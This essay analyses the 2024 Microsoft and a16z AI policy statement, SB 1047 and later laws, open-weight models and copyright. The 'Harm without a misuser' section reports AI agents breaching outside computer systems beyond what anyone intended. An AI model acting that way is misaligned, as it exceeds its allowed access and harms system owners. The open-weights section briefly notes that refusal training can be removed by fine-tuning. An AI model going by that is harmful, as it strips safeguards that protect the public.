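# The Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz "AI for Startups" Statement of November 2024

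## What the statement says and where the two firms stood before it

*AI for Startups* is a policy statement on artificial intelligence that Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, published together on 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election. Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive, and Brad Smith, vice-chair and president, signed for Microsoft. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed for a16z, which they founded. Each company posted the text on its own site. Microsoft's copy lists Nadella first, and a16z's lists Horowitz first (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

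The partnership was unexpected, including to McKay (2024), who welcomed it in *Microsoft and a16z Propose Joint Public Policy Ideas for AI Startups*. Microsoft was worth about $3 trillion at the time, while a16z invests in young companies, many of them in AI. a16z calls technology startups "Little Tech" and large established companies "Big Tech", and it had spent much of 2024 accusing Big Tech of using AI regulation to shut startups out. Microsoft had spent much of 2023 asking Congress for that kind of regulation. The joint statement doesn't mention a16z's accusations or Microsoft's requests to Congress.

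### The seven proposals

The signatories address US policymakers and make seven proposals:

- AI laws should help US technology companies succeed, should focus on how people apply and misuse the technology, and should exist only where their benefits outweigh their costs.
- Regulators should leave developers free to choose among AI models, and to choose how they sell what they build, without favoring any one platform.
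- Regulators should protect open-source AI.
- Governments should support "open data commons", pools of data run in the public interest, by releasing useful data sets and making sure that startups can get at them.
- Copyright law should not stop machines from learning from data as people do, which the signatories call "the right to learn".
- The US government should invest in AI and review its purchasing so that more startups can sell to it.
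- Public policy should pay for digital literacy, job skills and retraining.

The statement does not define "open-source AI". The signatories seem to mean what specialists call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The distinction was under debate that week. Siegler pointed out in *Dispatch 001* that the body that sets such definitions had just issued guidelines under which Llama, the best-known downloadable model family, would not count as open source. Andreessen was on the board of Meta, which develops Llama.

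Siegler found the statement "largely vanilla", and most of it is. Its support for digital literacy, for example, has few opponents in Washington. The consequential proposals are those on regulation, open source and copyright, and the one on regulation needs the closest reading because it is the vaguest.

The passage is five sentences long. In the second, Nadella and colleagues recommend an approach that "recognizes regulatory frameworks that focus on the application and misuse of technology". "Recognizes" is a weak verb, since a law could recognize such frameworks and also contain other provisions. The fifth sentence is stronger. In it, they write that laws that reduce harm from AI "should focus on the risk of bad actors misusing AI" and should try not to create new barriers to starting or growing a business.

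Both sentences point toward use-based regulation, meaning rules on what people do with AI, such as fraud or discrimination. The alternative is model-level regulation, which requires a model's developer to test it, report on it or get a license for it, however people later use it. The signatories never say that use-based rules should be the only ones. The word "focus" leaves room for a modest testing requirement, and a supporter of one could probably have signed the sentence. But "bad actors misusing AI" is also narrower than use-based regulation normally is. It doesn't cover a bank whose lending software discriminates by accident, or a system that does something dangerous that nobody asked for, because neither case involves a bad actor.

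The statement's cost-benefit sentence is slightly lopsided. The statement says policymakers should count "unnecessary bureaucratic burdens to startups" among the costs of a rule, but it doesn't say what they should count among the benefits.

The statement omits several terms that readers might expect. It does not use the word "frontier" and contains nothing specific to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nor does it use the word "licensing", which refers to a system in which a developer or a data center needs government permission before it trains, runs or releases certain models. It does not use the words "federal" or "preemption" (the displacement of state law by federal law), or ask Congress to override the states. The copyright paragraph does not mention "fair use", the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission, judged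 case by case. The signatories also name no bill, not even California's SB 1047, a model-level safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a month before.

McKay took the proposals as a case for "light-touch regulation", a phrase the signatories do not use. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* discussed them alongside US government plans to restrict AI models, which the signatories do not mention. Both inferences are reasonable, and the second is consistent with the open-source paragraph. In the statement, the two firms lean against model-level regulation without rejecting it, so readers have to look at what each firm had said before to judge how far it meant to go.

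### Microsoft in 2023: licenses for the most powerful models

Microsoft had earlier published a detailed position with a quite different emphasis. On 25 May 2023, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) set out a five-point "blueprint" for public policy. Its third point was a legal framework that would follow the way engineers build AI systems, with different duties at each of three layers.

Applications, the programs that people use, such as ChatGPT, are at the top. For these, Smith mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, even if software makes the decision. Agencies would need more AI expertise, but in many areas no new statutes.

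Below the applications are the models. Smith thought that most models needed no new rules and wanted to keep the existing range of them out of the scheme. For a small class of "highly capable" models he proposed new law, a new regulator and licenses. A developer seeking one might have to

- notify the regulator before a large training run,
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities,
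- have experts inside and outside the company test it before release, and
- keep monitoring it afterwards.

To decide which models fall into that class, Smith suggested starting with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He called it an imperfect proxy that would not last, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. He wanted to replace it soon with a threshold based on what a model can do.

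The bottom layer is the data center. Its operator would also need a license, and would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. Smith borrowed a rule from banking, "know your customer", under which operators would, in sensitive cases, check who was using a powerful model. They might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, could run only in licensed facilities, where the operator could stop them if the safeguards in the application failed.

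Microsoft would have been subject to this scheme at every layer. It had built the Iowa supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. It also sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud and put the model into its own products. Its support for the scheme can be read as volunteering for regulation, or as backing rules whose paperwork it could afford better than its rivals could. Kahn's *Microsoft* (2023), published in *Fortune* on the day the blueprint came out, raised the second, less charitable reading. Some people feared regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Kahn also saw a practical problem for developers of open models, who could hardly know their customers when anyone can download the software and use it for almost anything. Smith had tried to address some of these concerns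 in advance, writing that a licensed data center need not belong to a giant like Microsoft and that a developer could build and license its own.

Large technology companies did not all want licensing in 2023. Smith was endorsing a call for it that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in the Senate the week before. Kahn reported that Google published a policy paper that same week that proposed relying on existing regulators rather than creating a new agency.

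Microsoft repeated its position in Senate testimony on 12 September 2023. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) wrote that Microsoft "supports this approach", referring to a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The framework included an independent oversight body and a licensing regime for "AI models and uses", so it covered models as well as their uses. Smith argued that the behavior of frontier models was too hard to predict, and the possible effects too large, to leave to self-regulation. He added one reservation that was missing from the blueprint's licensing plan, which was that Congress should think hard about how licenses would affect open-source models and about keeping an "innovative open source ecosystem".

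### The AI Access Principles

On 26 February 2024, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Microsoft (2024) published its AI Access Principles, eleven commitments about how it would run its cloud and other AI infrastructure. The same day, it announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer of open models. Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* called Microsoft's turn toward open-source developers a "big change" and reported that about 1,500 of the roughly 1,600 models Microsoft then offered through its cloud were open source.

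Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and competition regulators had begun to ask whether a few large firms would dominate AI. The principles, which were voluntary, were partly a response to this scrutiny. Microsoft wrote that they implied no lack of respect for regulators.

The joint statement cites these principles, and its second proposal turns Microsoft's promise about its own conduct into a request to regulators. In February Microsoft, a dominant cloud company, promised developers "the flexibility to choose which AI models to use wherever they are building solutions" and said it would not tilt the playing field to its own advantage. The November statement uses nearly the same words to ask regulators to permit that flexibility and not to tilt the playing field toward any one platform.

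*AI for Startups* leaves out two of Microsoft's more demanding earlier commitments. Microsoft had promised not to use developers' non-public data to compete with their models, and to make it easy for customers to move their data to another cloud. A startup that depends on a large cloud provider would presumably care about both.

### a16z in 2024: regulation as a weapon of incumbents

a16z came to the subject as an opponent of Microsoft's policy, and of Smith by name. In May 2024 two of its general partners, Martin Casado and Katherine Boyle, wrote an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal about a new board that was to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI safety. Nadella was a member, as Morris (2024) had reported in *Fortune*. Casado and Boyle objected that none of the 22 members represented startups. They quoted Smith, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the need for controls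 or on the dangers of open models, and then questioned the motive behind such calls. The true purpose of AI regulation, they believed, was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups".

They argue that heavier rules are harder for a startup, an academic or a hobbyist to follow, while a large company can pay the cost of compliance. On this account, large companies can even praise open models in public, because the rules will take effect once an open model becomes a competitive threat. They cite Microsoft itself as a precedent. In the 1990s and early 2000s it often questioned the security of open-source software, and its former chief executive Steve Ballmer called the Linux operating system "a cancer".

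Casado and Boyle's argument is plausible about who would bear the costs, and Kahn had made a similar point about open models a year earlier. It is weaker on motive, because they infer what Smith and the others wanted from who would gain and from how Microsoft had behaved twenty years before. They do not discuss the licensing plan itself or Smith's reservation about open source. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, addressed licensing more directly soon afterwards in an op-ed for The Information, writing that large incumbents had used the Senate's AI forums in late 2023 to push for licensing that would largely cut out competitors.

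It was less clear what a16z wanted instead. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told Axios (*Startups and VCs step up their D.C. game*, 2024) that the firm was not yet backing any particular bill. His main complaint about the Senate's new AI roadmap was that it included so little about allowing open-source AI.

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) generalized the complaint in *The Little Tech Agenda*, arguing that companies that start small grow dominant and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting laws written that new startups cannot meet. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech and oppose those who did not. Most of the essay is about subjects other than AI, including banking, taxes, defense purchasing, nuclear power and immigration. It also complained that agencies were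 blocking large companies from buying startups. That grievance already suited both camps, since such sales are one of the ways a venture capital firm gets paid.

### Who moved, and on what

Four months later, the same two founders signed a statement saying that Little Tech and Big Tech "can work successfully together". It quotes the *Agenda*'s line about the freedom "to research, to invent, to create jobs, to build the future" but omits the surrounding accusation against incumbents. It describes the *Agenda* as a set of ideas for AI innovation through regulation that creates an even playing field. That is a mild summary, since the *Agenda* accuses big companies of trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle".

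So a16z changed its position on who its opponents were, but it is hard to find any policy position it gave up. It had wanted protection for open models, and the statement devotes a whole proposal to them. It had complained that federal purchasing favored incumbents, and the sixth proposal calls for purchasing that lets more startups in. The firm also kept its distinction between large and small companies. In *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, an election-day podcast episode that followed the statement, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed the problem of regulating powerful technology companies while leaving Little Tech free.

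Microsoft's policy positions changed more on some subjects than on others. Its position on applications hardly changed, since Smith had already relied on existing law there in 2023. Its position on open models changed a great deal, though the shift had begun by February. The 2023 blueprint noted that many experts considered secrecy about model weights essential for security. In November, Nadella and colleagues said open models could improve security because more people can inspect them for flaws. The purpose of Microsoft's proposals on government purchasing also changed. Smith had wanted the government to buy critical AI systems only from vendors who attested that they followed a federal risk-management framework, and the November statement drops that condition.

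The largest change is that the statement omits the strictest parts of Smith's plan: the new regulator, the licenses for models and data centers, and the notice of large training runs. Smith did not withdraw these proposals in the joint text, and a company can leave a view out of a joint document because its partner would not sign it. But the omission looks deliberate. The signatories cite Microsoft's Access Principles and a16z's *Agenda*, but not Smith's blueprint or Senate testimony. They also don't explain why either firm moved. They come closest when they grant that the companies "might not agree on everything", then add that "this is not about our differences".

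## Regulating the use of AI instead of the model

The request that AI laws focus on application and misuse predated the November 2024 statement. California's legislature had debated the same idea for much of that year over SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February, both houses passed in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed in September. Opponents of the bill had taken the joint statement's position, sometimes in similar words. NetChoice wrote in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

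### One cyberattack under two kinds of law

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to plan an attack on an electricity grid, and the attack causes $600 million in damage.

Under use-based rules, the duty falls on the gang that carries out the attack. US federal law already makes it a crime to break into and damage computer systems, whether the attacker wrote the code or had a model write it. The law applies to everyone at all times, and prosecutors enforce it after an attack or attempted attack. The model's developer is liable only if it knowingly helped or a victim can show that it was negligent.

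Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about how much developers have to fear from negligence claims. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two firms on 1 July 2024 that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, in a letter from its chief legal officer, that this liability was limited because software usually comes with a contract, which tends to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That argument applies less clearly to a grid operator that has no contract with the developer.

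Model-level rules start much earlier, before anyone has used the model at all. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) placed most of its duties on the developer of a "covered model". This meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A developer had to

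- protect the model against theft and misuse before training began, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests,
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place,
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, and
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

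The grid attack could count as a critical harm under SB 1047. The bill's definition included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The Attorney General could sue, and the case would depend largely on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, judged partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of developers of similar models. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or about $10 million for a model at the bottom of the range, on top of any damages. The gang would still be guilty of a federal crime, because the bill left other laws in place. Both sides wanted to punish misuse, but they disagreed about whether the law should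 do more than that.

The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Smith had asked for similar checks in 2023, and Microsoft, as a large cloud company, would presumably have had to make them. Smith had also asked for licenses, which SB 1047 did not require. The earlier draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described in June came closer to licensing, since developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model from 2028 onward. The final text only required an auditor to check compliance once a year.

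Wiener weakened the bill further in August. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received developers' safety protocols and audit reports. Developers would instead publish these documents with redactions. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in tort law. The final text also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, acknowledged this change but argued that most of the bill's core problems remained.

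### Did SB 1047 reach startups?

Wiener wrote in July that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". a16z replied that the bill did apply to startups because of its "arbitrary and shifting threshold".

Startups often fine-tune models that others built. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70×10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2×10^20 operations. The bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations is about 70,000 times higher, so a startup would have to train the same model on about 71 trillion tokens to reach it.

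The billion-token job also costs far less than the bill's floor of $10 million. If an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the job takes about 290 chip-hours and costs less than $1,000.

a16z had several replies, of uneven quality. One was that many AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That is a fair objection to Wiener's phrase "not startups", since a company can be young and still train a very expensive model. But few startups do this, and the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, which can be much less than a company has raised.

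a16z was also right that fine-tuning had no cost floor in the text it was reading. At the prices assumed above, 3×10^25 operations cost about $60 million in 2024, so the omission would have made little difference at first. It would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. The final text closed the gap with the $10 million floor.

Andreessen Horowitz's broadest claim concerned "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies with small changes. Because derivatives had no threshold, the firm concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". This looks like a misreading, because the duties fell on developers, defined as those who had trained the original model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. The June draft already had a similar definition. A startup that ran a copy, or fine-tuned one below the threshold,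 would have had no developer's duties, because the company that trained the original was responsible for the derivative.

a16z also argued that the thresholds would catch more and more companies, since the compute used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. It counted at least three models that already exceeded 3×10^25 operations. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the three models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) had used that much in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

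The letter compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. The comparison is poor because SB 1047 also had a cost condition. If the cost of 10^26 operations dropped to $20 million, the bill would not cover a model trained with that much compute. A state agency could update the compute thresholds from 2027, but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* it could not change the dollar amounts.

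a16z's better argument was indirect. Many startups build on models that they can download for free, so they could suffer if large developers stopped releasing them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported Meta's view that developers would hold models back for fear of being held responsible for everything people did with them. The bill's text gave some grounds for that fear. A developer had to test for the risks of later modifications and take reasonable care over derivatives, which is hard to do once anyone can download the model. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the goal of responsible AI development but wanted changes to avoid harm to the open-source community.

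Wiener did address one of these objections, a16z's complaint that developers had to be able to shut down even models outside their control. The June draft does read that way, but the final text limits the duty to models the developer controls. Developers were still responsible under the final text for foreseeable misuse of their open-weight models. Any estimate of how many developers would have stopped releasing models is a guess. The effect would have been on future models, since no model already released met the main threshold.

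It is unclear which of these arguments Microsoft made. The Markup reported that Microsoft, Meta and Google had sent lawmakers lengthy letters. It quoted the other two companies' objections but none of Microsoft's, and mentioned Microsoft's letter only as one of several that contained little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Microsoft is not on the Assembly committee's June list of registered positions. BSA, a software trade association with Microsoft and OpenAI among its members, is listed as "oppose unless amended", but that is weak evidence of any single member's position.

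### The case for regulating use

a16z's main argument for use-based rules is that the worst uses of AI are already crimes. Its August letter listed federal laws against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and argued that a law aimed at AI "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would add little. It also pointed out that US technology companies had usually been free to research and develop products with little regulation until they offered them to the public.

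The statement's second argument, which Casado and Boyle had made earlier, is that compliance costs burden a startup more than a large company. This is persuasive against a model-level law that covers everyone, but much less so against one that applies only to models with at least $100 million in computing costs, because legal work would be a small part of such a budget.

General-purpose models pose a different problem because their developers cannot foresee every use. The software trade association SIIA (2024) argued that SB 1047 would effectively prohibit the release of adaptable models, even though adaptability is their whole purpose. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. House Science Committee Democrats also opposed the bill, writing in a letter that the standards and evaluations it relied on were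 "significantly underdeveloped", and a16z made a similar complaint about audits.

Newsom's reasons were somewhat different. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so. He argued that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. This objection concerns the bill's threshold, so it could support a law covering more models as easily as one regulating how AI is used.

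The opponents were less specific about what they wanted instead. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* proposed requiring certain best practices, prohibiting some applications and punishing bad actors. Wiener complained in July that a16z had offered no realistic alternative for reducing catastrophic risk. The firm's August reply ended with more of an aim than a proposal, asking for regulation that minimizes "the risk of negative outcomes" without restricting innovation.

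### Harm without a misuser

Punishing misuse works best when the authorities can catch the offender and a court can compensate the victim. Compensation can't help people who have died, and an attacker in a country that won't extradite has little to fear from an American prosecutor. A frontier developer is usually a known company with assets a court can reach, which is a practical reason to place some of the duty on the developer. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the House Democrats preferred federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. Those controls are reasonable for weapons that require special materials or equipment, but they don't help with cyberattacks.

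AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included damage by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. This was mostly hypothetical in 2024, but in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) breached outside computer systems during testing and routine work, although nobody had meant them to.

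The joint statement's focus on bad actors doesn't help with these incidents. A broader use-based law helps more, because a company that runs an agent is using it, and a victim can sue the company for negligence. Criminal law is less useful, since computer crimes generally require a person who intended the access. Use-based rules of this kind also don't require anyone to test the agent beforehand or to report what it did.

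SB 1047 would have only partly addressed the incidents. It required developers to assess a model before using it, but not while they were using it only for training or "reasonable evaluation", so some testing would have been exempt. Its security and shutdown duties began before training, so they would have applied to any covered model. The developer might also have had to report the incidents, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Reporting seems the most relevant of the bill's provisions here, and it is among the cheapest to comply with.

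### Who has to prove what

The joint statement's cost-benefit test is much easier to apply to common harms, such as discrimination in lending, than to rare and severe ones, because regulators can count cases of common harms before and after a rule.

Suppose a rule costs developers $20 million a year in total. If it guards against one kind of disaster that would do $500 million of damage, it must cut the yearly probability of that disaster by 4 percentage points to break even. For a $50 billion disaster, a cut of 0.04 percentage points is enough, and nobody can measure a change that small. It would also take a long time to learn from experience whether the rule works. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 98 percent chance of twenty years without a disaster even with no rule.

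The result then depends heavily on who has to make the case. As worded, the joint statement puts that burden on whoever proposes a law. The House Democrats did the same in August 2024 when they cited a "lack of evidentiary basis" for a law as restrictive as SB 1047. SIIA went further and endorsed a description of the bill as a consent order for an industry presumed guilty.

Wiener thought there was already enough reason to act. He cited warnings from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and argued that the large labs had publicly promised to do the testing anyway. If the labs already test their models, a law requiring it would add little burden, but also little benefit unless competition led one of them to stop. Wiener answered that companies can change their voluntary commitments when their leadership or the pressures on them change. a16z called the bill's burdens "tremendous"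 and its benefits to California "essentially nil" without estimating either.

The AI developer Anthropic said publicly that it thought the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs" and that the company could feasibly comply (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it had suggested several of the amendments, but it also expected to bear some of the costs.

A law can also divide the burden of proof after it passes. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models were safe. Under the final text, the Attorney General would probably have had to show that a developer had failed to take reasonable care. The August amendments moved some of the burden from companies to the state.

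### Model-level rules since the veto

California now has a model-level law. Newsom approved Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the draft it analyzed, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Under a late change, developers must give the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, according to the committee. Anthropic supported the bill. BSA (2025) opposed it in August 2025, before the final amendments.

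New York's RAISE Act also puts safety and reporting duties on developers of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for the most capable models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. A US developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must therefore follow rules on the model itself, whatever Congress decides.

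## Open models and the right to learn from copyrighted work

Most startups depend on models built by others, and training any model requires other people's data. *AI for Startups* addresses these needs with proposals on open-source AI, open data and copyright.

### What a startup can do with downloaded weights

A startup that uses an open-weight model downloads the model's parameters, or weights, and runs the model on chips it owns or rents. It often fine-tunes the model on its own material, such as old customer questions with good answers. Its customers' data never has to reach the model's developer. With a closed model, the startup sends every request to the developer or a cloud company, which usually charges by the amount of text.

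Nadella and colleagues claim that open models increase choice, that startups can get them for free, and that outside scrutiny may make them safer.

The claim about choice is sound. A startup with its own copy of an open model can change it, move it to another cloud, and keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business.

A startup can download an open model's weights for free but must pay for the hardware to run them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fills most of the memory of two H100 chips. At $3 an hour each, the two chips cost about $4,400 a month, no matter how few customers the startup has. A startup with little traffic may pay less for a closed model. It can also pay a cloud company by use for an open model, and competition should hold the price down because any cloud company can offer the same model.

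### Scrutiny without recall

The safety claim relies on an analogy with open-source software, in which outsiders find flaws in the code, maintainers publish corrections, and users install them. This process works less well for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Outsiders learn about a model mostly by running it, though open weights also let them study its internal workings, which developers of closed models seldom allow. If they find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall copies of the old one, so anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using them.

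Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a user who has the weights can undo this with some fine-tuning on examples of compliance. Filters on dangerous answers and bans on abusive accounts work only on the developer's own servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in July 2023 that developers can moderate the use of a model they control, but that a released one is "entirely out of our hands", in testimony quoted in SmarterX's *Microsoft Is One of 25 Tech Giants to Back Open-Weight AI*.

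Amodei saw room for small and medium-sized open models but worried about frontier ones. That distinction seems right. If a model can do little harm, nobody needs to recall it, and outside study is a clear benefit. The balance is different for a model that is good at planning cyberattacks. Nadella and colleagues don't make this distinction in their proposal. Microsoft signed it while also selling access to OpenAI's closed models.

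### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Both firms returned to the subject on 24 July 2026 in an open letter on US policy. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, a16z, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter. SmarterX reported that Nadella endorsed it and called open-weight models essential to a healthy AI ecosystem. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

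US policymakers were then debating whether to ban Chinese AI models, and the Chinese lab Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American ones. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune*. Willison thought it was aimed at any move by the US government to limit open weights on safety grounds. He thought the concern reasonable because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks that summer. A similar order would have much less effect on a startup that had already downloaded its model, because downloaded weights can't be recalled, even if the model is dangerous.

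The letter's signatories acknowledge the risks more openly than Nadella and colleagues did in 2024. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models of similar ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

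This argument is partly persuasive. Closed models do fail, and a country that relied on two or three of them would be fragile. But defenders can use closed models too, and the signatories don't explain why defense requires weights that attackers can also download. A bank that can't send its code to an outside company has a good reason to want downloadable weights, but most defenders probably have no such reason.

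The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which resembles the 2024 cost-benefit test. Waiting until harm has been demonstrated is riskier with open weights than with a model that its developer can switch off.

The letter also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. Microsoft and a16z had made much the same argument about books and articles in 2024.

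### How the argument for a right to learn works

The copyright paragraph of *AI for Startups* is short, and its argument has roughly four steps:

1. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and leaves facts and ideas free.
2. People may therefore read a work and use what they learn from it without asking the author.
3. Machines learn from data "in the same way as people".
4. So copyright should not stop machines from learning.

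The point about facts and ideas is settled law, but the comparison between people and machines has a problem: a person can read a library book without copying it, and a developer can't train a model that way. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a court filing that favors the AI companies, describes training as making copies of the works and then converting them into numbers. Copyright reserves copying to the owner, so the copies made during training would need a justification even if the model retained only material that anyone may use.

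Fair use can provide a legal basis for copying a work without permission. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, courts favor "transformative" uses, which add something new and serve a different purpose from the original.

Unlike fair use, the statement's right to learn doesn't require weighing factors, and it has no exception for a machine whose output competes with the works it learned from. It would give developers more certainty than fair use does and give authors less protection. However, Nadella and colleagues don't ask Congress to enact this right. They write that copyright should not be "co-opted" to stop machines from learning, which suggests they think the law, properly read, already permits such learning.

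### From "fair learning" to "freedom to learn"

*Fair Learning* (Lemley and Casey, 2021) made a closely related case before the statement, which does not cite it. The paper argued that copyright law should generally "allow robots to learn," and that courts should count it in favor of fair use when someone copies a work to get at what copyright doesn't protect. For example, a developer who copies a photograph of a stop sign wants the system to recognize stop signs, and has no interest in the photographer's choice of lighting.

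Supporters of a right to train on copyrighted work argue that licensing is impractical. A training set may hold millions of works with thousands of owners, and a developer can't plausibly find and pay them all. Supporters conclude that giving the owners a claim would stop developers from using the works instead of getting the owners paid.

Lemley and Casey are more cautious than the statement. They argue within fair use, so a court would still weigh the other factors. They also say the case for fair use gets much harder when a developer wants the expression itself, as in training a system to make songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They were writing before ChatGPT, when recognizing objects was a typical task. A modern chatbot can explain a news event or write a pastiche of a living novelist, so their argument supports some of the purposes it is trained for but not others.

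a16z later developed its own version. Matt Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, set out a principle on the firm's site in February 2026: if people can lawfully get at information, they may read it, analyze it and build on it, with or without AI. He asks policymakers to reaffirm fair use, to stop publishers from using contracts to take away what copyright law allows, and to prohibit unlawful access. Developers may not get around a paywall, for example, and copyright still forbids infringing outputs.

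This position is more careful than the one from 2024. Perault grounds the freedom in the people who use AI, so he relies less on the idea that machines learn as people do. His argument works well when someone asks a model to summarize an article they have paid for, but less well for training, in which a company copies millions of articles without anyone reading them. His main precedent is the search engine, which also copies pages without negotiating with every publisher. But search engines send readers to the publisher, while a chatbot may answer the question itself. Perault acknowledges that some publishers already report losing traffic.

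### Whole works, scale and substitutes

Opponents object that training copies entire works, whereas a reader who quotes a book takes a few lines. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that news organizations made this argument in court in October 2026, accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting to copy whole articles freely. The objection isn't decisive on its own, because courts have sometimes excused complete copying, as they did for Google's scans of library books, which let users search the text and see only snippets.

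Scale is a stronger objection. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Reading them all at five minutes each, without sleep, would take a person about a century. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) argue that the freedom to learn was a bargain that relied on human limits, since no one person could memorize thousands of artists' works and produce variations on them. They expect AI-generated variations to compete with the originals and weaken the incentive to create new works.

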